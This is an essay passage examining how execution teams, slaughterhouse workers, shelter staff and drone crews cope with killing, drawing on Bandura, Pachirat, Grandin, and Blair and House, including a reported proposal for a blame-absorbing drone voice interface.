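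The researchers assessed all eight of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. Their questionnaire contained 19 statements. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación, these included statements that the Bible teaches that murders must be avenged, that murderers have forfeited the right to live, and that executions are now carried out in ways that minimise suffering.

The execution teams showed the most moral disengagement. They gave the strongest moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty, were the most likely to deny personal responsibility, and dehumanised the prisoners most. The support teams rejected moral disengagement most firmly, followed by the uninvolved guards.

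How much staff disengaged seems to have depended more on what they did at an execution than on how near they were to it. Support teams were much closer to executions than uninvolved guards were, yet they disengaged less. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary, that staff disengaged more the closer they were to the execution, is therefore not quite accurate. A member of a support team has to treat the prisoner as a person to comfort him, while a member of an execution team has reason not to. But Bandura reports that support staff who took part in more executions moved towards disengagement, which he attributes to hearing families describe how their relatives had been murdered.

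In Bandura's account, five officers divide the strapping, each fastening one part of the body: the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, or the head. "We each have a small role on the team," one said. Getting used to the work is not always a comfort. One man, upset by his first execution but not by the next two or three, said, "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

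The study cannot show that taking part in executions causes moral disengagement, because it compares people who already had different jobs. Staff who believed in the death penalty may have been more willing to join an execution team, and those who were troubled by it may have left. Most of the 50 death row workers interviewed in earlier research worked there by choice, according to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*. Prisons may also have taught new team members to think as the old ones did. Causation could run in both directions if people who find it easy to justify executions join the team and then find more reasons after they have killed someone.

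The questionnaire has another weakness. A person who agrees that murderers have forfeited the right to live may be silencing his conscience, or he may hold a view he has thought about and would defend anywhere. Bandura quotes a member of an execution team who said he would stop if he felt the work was "against my morals and the bible", and treats this as an example of how moral purposes spare executioners a heavy emotional toll. The man could equally have a normally working conscience and have reached a conclusion that Bandura does not share.

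The researchers also did not compare teams that used a wall, a random circuit or a paralytic with teams that did not. At most, their results suggest how a tool could help. If a paralysed prisoner looks peaceful, it is easier to agree that executions minimise suffering, and Bandura says that executioners take comfort in the dignity of the process. *It’s Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, an analysis of three earlier works on execution teams, concludes that the execution process only partly protects officers from stress.

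### Idaho's search for a remote-controlled firing squad

In 2024 Idaho tried to execute Thomas Creech by lethal injection but had to stop because staff could not establan intravenous line. It was the first execution the state had failed to complete. Legislators had already made the firing squad a backup method in 2023. In 2025 they passed a law making it the main method from 1 July 2026, and no other state has it as the main method.

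When Governor Brad Little signed the 2023 law, he wrote that "fulfilling justice can and must be done by minimizing stress on corrections personnel", according to Fixler, in *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions*. In 2025 the prison department told the Idaho Statesman that it preferred a remote-operated system because this would allow executions "with minimal involvement from our staff". The department's director, Bree Derrick, said that if staff did have to take part directly, she would look for police officers who were "psychologically equipped" for it. Together, these statements document that sparing operators was a motive for seeking the remote system, and they are unusually good evidence because officials made them before they had anything to defend.

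Bruce Skaug, the legislator who sponsored the 2025 law, worried that the machine would fail, calling it "just one more thing that could go awry if the button doesn't work". He understood that a human firing squad would stand by as a backup. Its members would have had to train for the killing and wait through the execution, ready to shoot, so even a machine that worked would not have spared everyone. Someone would presumably have had to press the button, and staff would still have had to bring in the prisoner and strap him down.

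The department did not obtain a remote system. In June 2026 it published a protocol for a human squad of police volunteers: three shooters, two alternates and a team leader. Each must have held a police certificate for at least three years and must hit the target with every shot in a test. Only the prison director and a deputy may know their names.

The protocol gives every shooter a live round. Fixler reports that each of the three rifles holds a magazine with a single .308 round, and does not mention a blank. *Idaho releases protocol for execution by firing squad* (Luck, 2026) adds that the team leader puts one live round in each of three magazines for every firearm. The spare magazines are presumably for further volleys, since the director can order a second one if the prisoner shows signs of life after up to two minutes. Idaho had wanted to take its staff away from the rifles altogether,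 but its protocol does not include even the traditional blank. Each shooter will therefore know that he fired a bullet at the prisoner, though he may not know whose bullet was fatal.

The small size of the squad may explain the lack of a blank. The army could use nine blanks at Fort Hood because it had thirteen soldiers with rifles. With three shooters, one blank would leave only two bullets, and a single miss would leave only one on target. South Carolina also uses three riflemen, who each fire one round. When it shot Mikal Mahdi in 2025, staff did not pronounce him dead until four minutes later. His lawyers argued that the shooters had largely missed his heart, which state officials dispute.

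Bringing in the police moves the distress to other people and may not reduce it. Bryan Lovell, who heads a police union in Idaho, told Fixler that officers train to use deadly force against an immediate danger, and that a planned execution is at "the complete opposite end of the spectrum". He thinks they are no better equipped than prison officers to deal with the emotions afterwards. The police officers volunteer, and they will not have spent years guarding the prisoner. But they must rehearse at least every three months, then weekly once a court has issued a death warrant. In the final two days they must complete at least four training sessions and two rehearsals.

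As in Tokyo, the arrangement relieves prison staff only of the killing itself, and they still do much of the work around it. An escort team brings in the prisoner, and the medical team leader fixes a target over his heart, then watches an electrocardiogram for signs of life. The director reads the death warrant aloud.

When Idaho published the protocol, it had not executed anyone since 2012, and the developments reported since then are a lawsuit and a campaign. In July 2026, Creech and another long-serving prisoner, Gerald Pizzuto, sued the department over 13 of its procedures (Blessinger, 2026, *Inmates challenge firing squad policy, citing 13 disputed procedures*). A week later, campaigners put up a billboard in Boise that reads "Don't Shoot Tom Creech" (Ratliff, 2026, *Anti-death penalty advocates rally against Idaho’s firing squad protocol*). The billboard uses Creech's first name, and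 execution staff told Bandura and his colleagues that the work was easier when they did not know the prisoner.

### Sparing staff and hiding failures

The case for sparing execution staff distress is strong. They do not write the law, choose the sentence or hear the appeals, and if one of them refuses, the prison will usually find somebody else. It seems unfair for them to suffer most for a decision that so many people made from a distance. A retiring warden quoted by Bandura suspected that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would start the injection. If the warden was right, it is mostly jurors who lack restraint, and leaving a guard to suffer does little to restrain them. The argument is weaker for volunteers, like the soldiers at Fort Hood and the police officers in Idaho, because they could have declined.

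Staff have some influence over whether to stop an execution that is going wrong, but they can use it only if they can tell that something is wrong. In Idaho, the team knew that it could not get a needle into Creech. In Tennessee in September 2026, witnesses watched Christa Pike snore, gasp and complain about her arm for more than an hour before the state gave up. Tennessee had adopted a protocol at the end of 2024 that used only pentobarbital, without a paralytic, which would have silenced her. Pike survived, and in October a judge ordered the state to preserve the physical evidence, the emergency calls and the officials' communications (Hammond and Chowdhury, 2026, *Judge sides with Christa Pike’s attorneys*).

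Concealment can keep the operators themselves from noticing that an execution is going wrong, as it did when Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett in 2014. The team had put the needle in his groin and covered the area with a sheet to preserve his dignity. The drugs leaked into the surrounding tissue, and nobody noticed for some time because the sheet hid the swelling. Lockett writhed and spoke after officials had declared him unconscious, and he died about 43 minutes after the execution began. The procedure included a paralytic, which probably failed to take full effect because it was leaking too. If the anaesthetic alone had failed, Lockett might have lain still, and the staff and witnesses might have believed that the execution had gone well.

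The objection to concealment is much stronger for some of the four devices than for others. With a blank round or a random circuit, everyone can still see whether the prisoner is suffering, although a squad is harder to question after a bad shot if its members do not know who fired what. A wall can stop the operators from seeing a failure, but a window, better lighting or a camera would solve much of the problem without exposing their identities. The paralytic has no similar remedy because its function is to hide movement.

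An institution can also relieve its staff by allowing more time between executions, which hides nothing from them. In March 2024 Oklahoma officials asked the state's high court to space executions 90 days apart instead of 60, citing the "lasting trauma" of corrections officers. Judge Gary Lumpkin told the officials that prison staff needed to "suck it up" and "man up".

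## Divided labour in slaughterhouses and the killing of shelter animals

In 2004 the political scientist Timothy Pachirat took a job at a Nebraska slaughterhouse where workers killed 2,200 to 2,500 cattle a day, about one every twelve seconds. He wanted to know how killing on this scale comes to seem normal to the people who do it, and he did not tell his employers that he was doing research. Over about five months he hung livers in a cold room, drove cattle to slaughter, and worked in quality control. In *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011), he argues that the killing seemed normal largely because most workers could feel they had no part in it.

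### "Only the knocker"

Pachirat counted 121 distinct jobs on the kill floor, the department that turns live cattle into carcasses. He described the sequence in an interview with Solomon (2012), *Working Undercover in a Slaughterhouse*. Workers drive the cattle up a winding chute into a box, where a worker called the knocker shoots each animal in the head with a captive bolt gun, which fires a retractable steel bolt. The animal drops onto a conveyor belt. Other workers shackle its hind legs and hoist it onto an overhead line, which turns several corners and takes it out of the knocker's sight. The presticker and the sticker then cut the arteries and veins in its neck. It bleeds to death on its way to the tail ripper, who begins taking the body apart.

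The knocker's shot should leave the animal unconscious, and it then dies from loss of blood, so no one worker does all of the killing. Of the nearly 800 people who worked at the plant, Pachirat counts four as directly involved in the killing and says fewer than 20 could see it. Only the knocker both saw the cattle while they were conscious and shot them.

Walls hid the killing from everyone else. An employee could spend years in the front office, the cooler or the department that cuts up chilled carcasses without encountering a live animal. The kill floor was divided into a "dirty" side, where the cattle still had their hides, and a "clean" side, where the hides had been removed. Workers from the two sides took their breaks separately. Managers called the cattle "beef" once they left the trucks, an example of what Bandura calls euphemistic labelling. According to *The Flesh Underneath*, The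 Nation's review of the book, workers said that a cow would "come in to die", not that someone would kill it.

In Pachirat's account, his co-workers talked as if only the knocker killed, so anyone in the other 120 jobs could say that he took no part. Pachirat calls this a fiction, "but a convincing one". Unlike the officers at the Tokyo buttons, everybody in the slaughterhouse knew who did the killing. The workers divided the labour but put nearly all the responsibility on one man, which is almost the reverse of diffusion of responsibility.

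The knocker got no such relief. When Pachirat said he would like to learn the job, a co-worker named Tyler warned him that knockers had to see a psychologist or psychiatrist every three months, "Because, man, that's killing." Tyler may only have been repeating a rumour. Pachirat never managed to interview the knocker, who had the most reason to be distressed, so this is the weakest part of his account.

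The other workers still cared about cattle. During one afternoon break, many of them watched police corner a cow that had escaped from a slaughterhouse up the street and kill it with shotguns. In the lunchroom the next day they were angry and disgusted, and then they went back to work on a floor where 2,500 animals were killed each day. Some of the anger may have been about the shotguns, since a bolt to the head is quicker and tidier. But they had also seen this cow as a single animal in trouble, which few of them had the chance to do at work.

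Seeing the cattle did not always have this effect. As a quality-control worker, Pachirat could go anywhere on the kill floor and saw every stage of the killing, but the job kept his attention on temperatures, acid concentrations and bacterial counts. He had found it much harder to work in the chutes, where he drove frightened animals for four days, and was relieved to go back to working with the livers afterwards.

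### The mental health of slaughterhouse workers

Slaughterhouse workers seem to have worse mental health than other people, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the killing. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) reviewed 14 studies from seven countries, with samples of 13 to 4,407 workers. Workers did worse than the comparison group in every study that had one, though the gap varied widely. In one American sample, 13.8% screened positive for depressive symptoms, against 3.4% of the general public. In another, 4.4% had serious psychological distress, against 3.6%, and 81% reported no distress.

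National averages are a poor comparison because slaughterhouse workers are poorer than most people and often migrants. The most useful American study compared 291 women at a poultry plant, nearly all of them Black, with women from the same community who had not worked there for at least five years. Depressive symptoms were 80% more common among the poultry workers, even after the researchers adjusted for social and economic differences. In Denmark, researchers compared slaughterhouse workers with people in 44 other occupations, including janitors and home care workers, whose jobs were rated about the same as slaughterhouse work for dirtiness and prestige. Slaughterhouse workers did slightly but significantly worse than other people, but janitors and home care workers did not, so low status alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

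Neither study separates killing from the other bad parts of the job. Slaughterhouses are cold, damp and noisy, the work is monotonous, and in the United States about two workers a week lose a limb or part of one. People who already have mental health problems or a criminal record may also take these jobs because they can't find other work. The poultry workers became less depressed over five years, but many dropped out of the study, and those who left may have been the unhappiest. Slade and Alleyne conclude that the data can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the work causes the harm.

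If dividing the labour protects most workers, those furthest from the killing should be the healthiest. One American study found more distress on the kill floor than among the workers who cut up the meat. But in a Brazilian study of 951 workers, those in the cutting sector had the highest rates of depression and anxiety, and in a small Australian study, the people who handled carcasses scored highest for aggression, above kill floor workers. Slade and Alleyne take these results as evidence that working directly with animals is worst. But a carcass can't suffer, and repetitive cutting is hard on the body, so the results don't fit the simple idea that distance from the killing protects people. The refrain about the knocker may have given workers something to tell themselves without making them much healthier.

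Interviews provide better evidence that killing itself can be distressing. For *Slaughtering for a living*, Victor and Barnard (2016) interviewed 13 slaughter-floor workers and two managers in South Africa. Workers described shock, guilt and shame after their first kill, and some had recurring nightmares. Their later ways of coping included religion, family support, alcohol, drugs and emotional detachment. The psychologist Rachel MacNair uses the term "perpetration-induced traumatic stress" for trauma symptoms, such as nightmares, in people who caused the harm. Torella (2025) applies the term to slaughterhouses in *This overlooked cause of PTSD is only going to get worse*.

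Workers' calm is harder to interpret. In a German study of experienced slaughterers, which the advocacy research group Faunalytics summarises in *How Slaughterhouse Workers Learn To Emotionally Detach*, supervisors picked the interviewees. The researcher could not tell whether the men were really unmoved or pretending for the interview.

### Caring for an animal and then killing it

Staff in American animal shelters kill about 1.5 million animals a year, some of them healthy, according to *The Impact of Caring and Killing on Physiological and Psychometric Measures*, a pilot study from 2020. They have usually looked after the animals first, which the sociologist Arnold Arluke called the caring-killing paradox. Laboratory caretakers have the same problem. *Laboratory Animal Welfare Meets Human Welfare* (2020) notes that they sometimes have to kill their own animals and cannot hand the task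 to somebody else. Neither group can attribute the killing to a separate worker, as slaughterhouse staff can with the knocker, who stuns the animals.

Shelter workers' distress sometimes saves an animal. *Animal sheltering*, a 2023 literature review, quotes a shelter worker on what happens when managers give a fearful cat a few days. "I need to get this cat to like people in three days!" the worker said, and described spending lunch breaks with the cat to make it adoptable. Moral feedback should prompt this kind of effort. It works here partly because the worker knows which animal is in danger and has some time to act. The people on Pachirat's line had neither advantage.

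Professional guidance on euthanasia explicitly considers the effect on staff. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) lists 14 criteria for judging a method in its *Guidelines for the Euthanasia of Animals* (2020), including the "documented emotional effect on observers or operators". The 2020 edition is still current. AVMA planned to begin revising it in spring 2026 and expected the work to take two to three years. The Association of Shelter Veterinarians (2024) generally recommends sedating an animal before euthanasia because this "improves the experience for animals and personnel".

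Most of the measures the AVMA recommends for staff distress involve no device. They include proper training, rotating the duty, support from colleagues and time off. Research cited in its guidelines suggests that staff cope better with fewer, longer sessions of killing than with frequent short ones, and that they find it harder to kill healthy, unwanted animals than old or sick ones. None of the recommended measures hides the animal from the person killing it, although rotation spreads the responsibility among staff.

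### When the easier method is worse for the animal

A killing method can look gentle and still be cruel, and the AVMA guidelines acknowledge that the most humane method is sometimes not the one people find least unpleasant to watch. Laboratory staff may dislike decapitating a rat with a small guillotine, but the rat appears to lose consciousness quickly. After a captive bolt has destroyed an animal's brain, its legs may paddle for a while in a spinal reflex that looks like struggling.

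Paralysing drugs can hide suffering in animals, as they can in prisoners. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) forbids using them alone on vertebrates but allows them in animals that are already unconscious. Its objection therefore applies to the three-drug method of execution only when the anaesthetic fails.

Gas raises a similar problem. A carbon monoxide chamber lets shelter staff close a door instead of holding a dog while it dies, but the Association of Shelter Veterinarians considers the method unacceptable. For other gases, veterinarians disagree about whether a quick death with brief, acute distress is better for the animal than a slower one in which it shows little aversion. Someone who has to watch may well prefer the slower death, and may find it hard to keep that preference out of their judgment of what is better for the animal.

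Killing methods that are hard on staff can also be bad for animals. One way to kill a young piglet is a single hard blow to the head, which works quickly if it is accurate. People who have to do this repeatedly dislike it and soon tire, which makes their blows less reliable. The AVMA asks them to look for alternatives, partly for the animals' sake. A bolt gun built for piglets would help both the workers and the animals.

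### Whether calmer staff treat animals better

The piglet example suggests that upset people do not necessarily behave well, which is a general reply to anyone who worries about relieving operators of distress. According to the AVMA, staff who repeatedly kill animals may become alienated from their work, which can lead to absenteeism, belligerence or "careless and callous handling of animals". *Mental Health Impact of Mass Depopulation of Swine on Veterinarians* (2022) reports that some research on shelter staff also found that following best practice eased the emotional effects of euthanasia. If so, skill may benefit both the animal and the worker.

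Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who led the AVMA's working group on physical methods, makes a version of this argument in a 2012 review of *Every Twelve Seconds*. She worked out which plant Pachirat had described and agrees that the treatment of cattle there was atrocious. Pachirat's supervisor had ordered him to use an electric prod on the animals' anuses. But she blames the management, and says she has seen cattle walk calmly to slaughter in well-run plants. She has a professional stake in this, since half the cattle in the United States pass through equipment she designed. She concedes that even the best equipment is worthless in a badly managed plant.

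The same review gives an example of distress failing to protect animals. The plant's head of quality assurance was supposed to carry out Grandin's welfare audit, which involves watching the cattle and counting how many moo in distress, fall or are prodded. She filled in the forms in her office instead, because watching the cattle suffer made her sad. Grandin had visited three other plants where staff faked the audit, and the cattle were handled badly in all three.

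Grandin's reply has some force, because a calmer auditor might have done the count. But it supports only the kind of relief that training provides, which makes it easier for people to watch an animal closely and notice when something goes wrong. An office or a wall relieves them by sparing them from watching. Grandin wants more people watching, through video links that she calls "electronic glass walls". UK law has required cameras in slaughterhouses since undercover videos showed staff abusing animals. Better handling is also a limited restraint, because it changes how the cattle die without giving anyone a reason to kill fewer of them.

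### What the line was built for

The relief that divided labour gives slaughterhouse workers is best treated as a side effect, since there is no good evidence that anyone designed the line to spare them. Pachirat told Solomon that he didn't think anybody had planned the process to keep each worker as far as possible from the violence. Separating the clean and dirty sides obviously serves food safety, because cattle arrive caked in faeces and vomit that must not reach the meat. Speed and cost can explain most of the other divisions. A new worker can learn one cut far sooner than all of butchery, and a plant that divides the work this finely can process three hundred cattle an hour with cheap labour.

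This conclusion rests partly on a lack of evidence, because Pachirat worked on the line and did not study the people who designed it. The industry now has advice on its staff in the AVMA's separate slaughter guidelines, which discuss human behaviour and training in every chapter on a species, according to dvm360's *AVMA updates guidelines on humane slaughter of animals*. But these guidelines appeared long after the line had taken its present form. If Tyler was right about the psychologists, the managers in Nebraska knew that the job could harm the knocker and responded with an appointment every three months.

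## Drone crews and the proposal for a voice that takes the blame

Most workers in Pachirat's slaughterhouse stood a few walls away from the killing and never saw it. The crew of an armed drone may sit thousands of miles from the people it kills, but it can see them clearly, sometimes for weeks before a strike and for hours afterwards. Other troops have not always taken this work seriously. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops nicknamed it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The Pentagon soon cancelled the medal. Distance protects drone crews from being shot at, but it doesn't seem to protect them nearly as well from distress.

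### How a crew works

Brandon Bryant operated the cameras on American Predator drones from 2006 to 2011. *Confessions of a Drone “Warrior”* (Power, 2013), a GQ article that draws on his account, describes him sitting next to the pilot in a dark, windowless metal box in Nevada. The pilot flew the aircraft and pulled the trigger. Bryant, the sensor operator, aimed a laser at the target and held it there to guide the missile. A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, often works somewhere else. Superiors, lawyers and analysts can also watch the video and send advice. A former British drone pilot joked about how many people could interfere in his control station with "a long screwdriver".

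Most of the job is watching. Bryant worked twelve-hour shifts, six days a week, and might circle one house for weeks, watching a man drink tea with friends or play with his children. When an order to strike came, the crew read through a long checklist and counted down. Afterwards Bryant kept the camera on the site, sometimes for hours, so the crew could report the result. He might see people collect the remains and carry them to a cemetery.

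Bryant's first strike, in early 2007, hit three men on a road in Afghanistan. His superiors said the men were carrying rifles, but he could not be sure. One man lost a leg and took a long time to die. Bryant watched in infrared, which shows heat, as the blood cooled on the ground and the man's body became the same colour as the earth.

If drones relieve their crews' distress at all, that is a side effect, because air forces adopted them for other reasons. The former British pilot interviewed in Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper* said that "the big advantage" was persistence. A jet might arrive five minutes before it had to drop a bomb, while drone crews watched the same area for three years and noticed when something changed. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), also mentions the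 lower physical risk to personnel. Some philosophers think this lower risk gives states a duty to use drones. Persistence probably makes the distress worse, because crews watch their targets for so long.

### What the surveys found

US Air Force researchers have produced most of the figures on distress among drone crews. In 2010 they surveyed 670 members of Predator and Reaper crews. About 20% reported high distress, and 5% had enough symptoms to be at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the survey with 1,094 people in 2012, which found lower rates of 10.72% for high distress and 1.57% for PTSD symptoms.

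*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reported a higher rate, 4.3% of 1,084 crew members. The ages and jobs of the two samples are so similar that both papers probably used the same survey. The rates differ because the researchers counted cases differently. The 1.57% scored at least 50 on a scale from 17 to 85, while the 4.3% had the combination of symptoms that a diagnosis requires, at moderate severity or worse. Both figures are below the 10–18% usually given for troops returning from deployment. A review of military medical records by Otto and Webber, cited in the second paper, found that doctors had diagnosed and treated PTSD in fewer than 1% of drone operators.

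Stress and burnout were much more common than PTSD. The Los Angeles Times article *Stress of combat reaches drone crews* (2012) reports high stress in 41% of sensor operators and 39% of intelligence coordinators, and burnout in about a fifth of each group. In other surveys, 26–29% of American civilian workers reported being very stressed, though the questions were different. In a separate study of 296 drone operators, 7–17% regularly had cynical thoughts or doubts about the significance of their work.

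Crews of manned aircraft are the fairest comparison for drone crews, because they also kill from a distance. Otto and Webber found that drone operators had mental health problems about as often as deployed pilots of manned aircraft. This fits the experience of Mary Cummings, a former F-18 pilot who coined the term "moral buffer". Scientific American quotes her as saying that she "saw everything through cameras and TV screens". She thinks it makes little difference whether the pilot is five miles up or 5,000 miles away.

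Elsewhere the results are mixed. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues found that 41 Israeli drone operators had average depression and anxiety well below the levels that suggest a diagnosis, although 78% of them had watched battlefield scenes. Xue and colleagues cite research that found burnout and PTSD symptoms among operators, but also a long-term study of US Army drone operators that suggested they had less PTSD than combat troops.

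These surveys are weak evidence about moral distress. The PTSD questionnaire covers nightmares, irritability and bad memories, and someone could feel deeply guilty without scoring high on it. The distress questionnaire covers relationships and general quality of life, so a bad shift pattern alone might give someone a high score. About half the crew members did not take part in the 2012 survey, and nobody knows whether they were better or worse off than those who did.

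When the Air Force asked crews what caused their stress, they mostly named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had been in the job for more than two years, were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD, though these factors explained very little of the difference between people. Hernando Ortega, an Air Force doctor, said that crews did not attribute their stress to seeing "people get blown up". But in his questionnaires they often expressed doubts about whether they had made the right call when helping troops on the ground, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 9* (2013). Such doubt is moral distress in the wide sense, even if the people who have it are more likely to complain about their working conditions.

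The American defence budget law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who fly drones in combat, which may provide better evidence. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the study is to cover moral injury as well as PTSD, depression, anxiety and burnout, and to include the analysts who support the crews.

### Why distance did not bring detachment

Dave Blair, a Predator pilot who had earlier flown gunships over Iraq, and Karen House, a counsellor to drone crews, expected distance to soften the experience of killing but found that many crews felt more connected to it. Their paper *Avengers in Wrath* (2017) starts from a theory by David Grossman, a writer and former army officer, that killing is more traumatic the closer one is to the victim. Blair and House agree, but think the distance that matters is mental. An operator's attachment to a target, which they call "cognitive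 combat intimacy", depends on how clearly the camera shows the target and how long the operator watches. A drone crew on another continent may know when the people it kills go to the market, while an artilleryman a few miles from his targets may know only their map coordinates.

The work also requires a kind of empathy. To keep the laser on a moving man, a sensor operator has to guess what the man would do if he heard a missile coming. In one case Blair and House describe, a pilot who was a parent waited hours for a suspected terrorist to walk far enough from his child. The shot spared the child, who then went to his father's body and began putting the pieces back together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

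An air force pilot's account of a strike in Iraq shows how much video can change the way a crew member feels about an attack. In *The Digital Face of Airpower*, Bolster (2023) recalls flying a tanker that refuelled two fighter jets in 2016 and seeing their bombs explode as a distant flash. Everyone on board was delighted. A couple of days later, the crew watched drone footage of the same strike, in which men climbed out of the rubble and further strikes killed several of them. Bolster felt grief and shame, despite never having pulled a trigger. Bolster's part in the strike had not changed, so the video, and perhaps the time to reflect, must account for the different reaction. The aircraft's commander, however, cheered when the survivors appeared.

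*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a laboratory experiment in which students felt less bad about apparently killing ladybirds when they did so by remote control from another room. The researchers note that long surveillance of a person might change this.

Drone crews also lack the excuse of self-defense that most soldiers have, because nobody is shooting at them. Blair and House describe the soldier's reasoning as "kill or be killed" and the drone crew's as "kill or someone else will be killed". The crew's reasoning works well when they are defending troops whose voices they can hear on the radio, and who may thank them afterwards. When they are hunting one man, they need to know whom his death will protect.

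Bryant often did not know who he was targeting. Before his second strike, nobody told him who was in the house he was about to destroy. About six seconds before the missile hit, he saw a small figure run around the corner and thought it was a child. He and the pilot asked an intelligence observer, who typed back that it was a dog. They replayed the tape several times and Bryant was certain it was not a dog, but the pilot's report mentioned neither a child nor a dog.

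Crews who reacted strongly did not all become more restrained. One operator refused to fire again after her first shot, even when her superiors threatened a court martial. Bryant slipped into what he called "zombie mode" and kept working for years. One day he looked at a board covered with photographs of targets and heard himself ask which of them was going to die. He left the Air Force in 2011, turning down a $109,000 bonus, and a therapist later diagnosed him with PTSD. He may not be typical, as *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* notes that only a handful of airmen had told their stories publicly almost two decades after the Predator's first armed mission.

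### The voice that takes the blame

Power's article on Bryant reports, in a parenthetical sentence, that researchers had proposed "a Siri-like user interface", a reference to Apple's voice assistant, to reduce the harm to crews. This "virtual copilot" would make the drone seem like a person and let the crew "shunt off the blame". In Bandura's terms, it would help crews displace responsibility. Power does not name the researchers. Gizmodo's *Psychologists Propose Horrifying Solution to PTSD in Drone Operators* repeated the claim with Power as its only source, and its headline described the researchers as psychologists, which Power had not done.

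The idea had already appeared in the press in 2012. In an interview for PRI's *The story behind the story*, the journalist David Axe said that drones would have voices to make it easier to "blame the machine". Wired's blog Danger Room reported that better controls could reduce operators' stress by letting them blame the robot, but warned that operators sometimes ought to feel guilty. It quoted Ryan Calo, who studied robots and the law at Stanford (Stanford CIS, *How to Prevent Drone Pilot PTSD*). Axe's article on future drones also quoted Calo (Stanford CIS, *Deadlier drones are coming*).

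Calo was interested in the subject by May 2010, when he attended Victoria Groom's doctoral defence at Stanford. Groom studied "self-extension", the feeling that a robot one controls is part of oneself. In her first experiment, with 56 people, operators felt less self-extension into a humanoid robot than into one shaped like a car. In *Should The Law Punish Robot Tasks Differently?*, Calo (2010) explained that people tend to attribute a humanoid robot's actions to the robot. The idea of a talking copilot rests on a similar principle.

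But Groom's advice for the battlefield was the opposite of the proposal Power reported. According to Calo, she suggested that designers might want to increase self-extension there, to remind operators of their culpability, and reduce it in search and rescue, to avoid trauma. Most likely, somebody applied the advice for rescuers to drone crews, though another researcher could have made the proposal independently. Without a named author or a design, it is best to treat the blame-taking voice as a story that journalists told in 2012 and 2013, not as evidence that any air force wanted one.

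Groom's results also give reason to doubt that the voice would work. In her second experiment, with 96 people, operators felt more self-extension when the robot acted autonomously, according to the summary of *Self extension into robots* (Groom, 2010). A drone that appeared to think for itself might therefore feel more like part of the operator. Neither experiment settles whether the voice would work, though, because self-extension is not the same as guilt.

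Bryant's experience gives a stronger reason to doubt the proposal. He could already blame the strangers who had chosen the targets, the pilot who had pulled the trigger, and the observer who had decided that the child was a dog. None of this relieved him much. The memory of what he had seen stayed with him, and a voice would not have removed it. A voice might do more for the operators Ortega described, who wondered whether they had made the right call, because they could tell themselves that the machine had made it. Unfortunately, their doubt might also make them look more carefully before the next strike.

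### Strengthening the crew's own judgment

Blair and House want crews to take more responsibility for a strike. Commanders far above the crew authorise it, but Blair and House found that crews suffered less if they had considered the reasons for it and agreed with them. They call this agreement "concurrence". Some crews found a strike less traumatic the better they knew the target, which Grossman's theory cannot explain.

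To account for this, Blair and House distinguish two kinds of enemy. A "tragic enemy" fights for understandable reasons, like a conscript defending his country, and killing him becomes harder the more one knows about him. A "malicious enemy" is someone like an Islamic State leader who has personally tortured and murdered people. The prospect of killing him becomes more distressing while the crew sees only a man with a family, then less distressing once it learns what he has done.

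A crew is most at risk in the middle of this curve, where it can see that the target is human but doesn't know why he has to die. Blair and House call this "just killing", and Bryant's second strike fits the description. Later, when Bryant was tracking senior figures for a special operations command, his superiors showed him presentations on who the targets were and what they had done, and he told Power that he liked this.

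Giving crews a blurrier picture could also move them away from the middle of the curve, back to its beginning. Blair and House reject this because crews would aim less accurately and because it would be a dishonest way to deal with killing. They propose giving crews more information about their targets and training them in moral reasoning, including whether the death of bystanders can ever be justified. They also want crews to have a formal debriefing after every shot, enough sleep, and a counsellor with the security clearance to discuss what happened.

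Crews need longer breaks as well. They go home every day, sometimes within an hour of killing someone, but for years they may never be more than 72 hours from possibly killing again. Some could not remember everyone they had killed. Blair and House worry that exhausted crews stop feeling anything, which lowers the immediate risk of moral injury but may do more damage later. They want whole units to stand down from combat for a time, as other units do after a deployment.

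The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Blair and House sketched the curve from experience with crews, mostly during the campaign against the Islamic State, and did not measure crew members' distress before and after they learned about a target. The curve also predicts relief only when the enemy is malicious. A crew that learns the man on the screen is a frightened conscript should be expected to feel worse.

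A more serious objection is that knowing the target could relieve a crew's distress without improving its judgment. Blair and House write that the crew member who knows his target can become an avenger or a "monster slayer", and that such noble ideas protect him from moral injury. Bandura would recognise this as moral justification, perhaps with some dehumanisation. The information also comes from the organisation that wants the strike. A squadron that told its crews only about a target's crimes could make them calm and determined by taking the blame off them in a more respectable way.

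A good test of the approach is therefore whether crews receive information that could make a strike harder to carry out. They should know how certain the identification is, who else is in the building and whether the target might be a tragic enemy. An institution that only wanted to relieve distress would have no reason to tell them.

Crews must also be able to refuse a strike. In the British air force, troops on the ground can clear a strike, but the pilot must also consent to it. Geographical Imaginations discusses a case from Peter Lee's book *Reaper Force* in which a crew had permission to kill an armed man who had come out of a compound in a Taliban area. The details seemed wrong, and the crew decided that he was a farmer. The controller on the ground told the pilot that "brothers are going to die because of you", but the pilot still refused to fire. A voice that took the blame for the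 farmer's death would have made it easier for the pilot to fire.

Caring about people does not always make a crew more cautious. Another British crew watched a sniper team repeatedly shoot at friendly troops through a hole in a wall and go back indoors. The crew practically begged for permission to fire, but the ground commander kept to the rules, and a British soldier was shot. The pilot said he had never come closer to "pulling a trigger without a clearance". Crews who exercise moral agency still need rules, particularly when they have spent weeks talking to the troops under fire.

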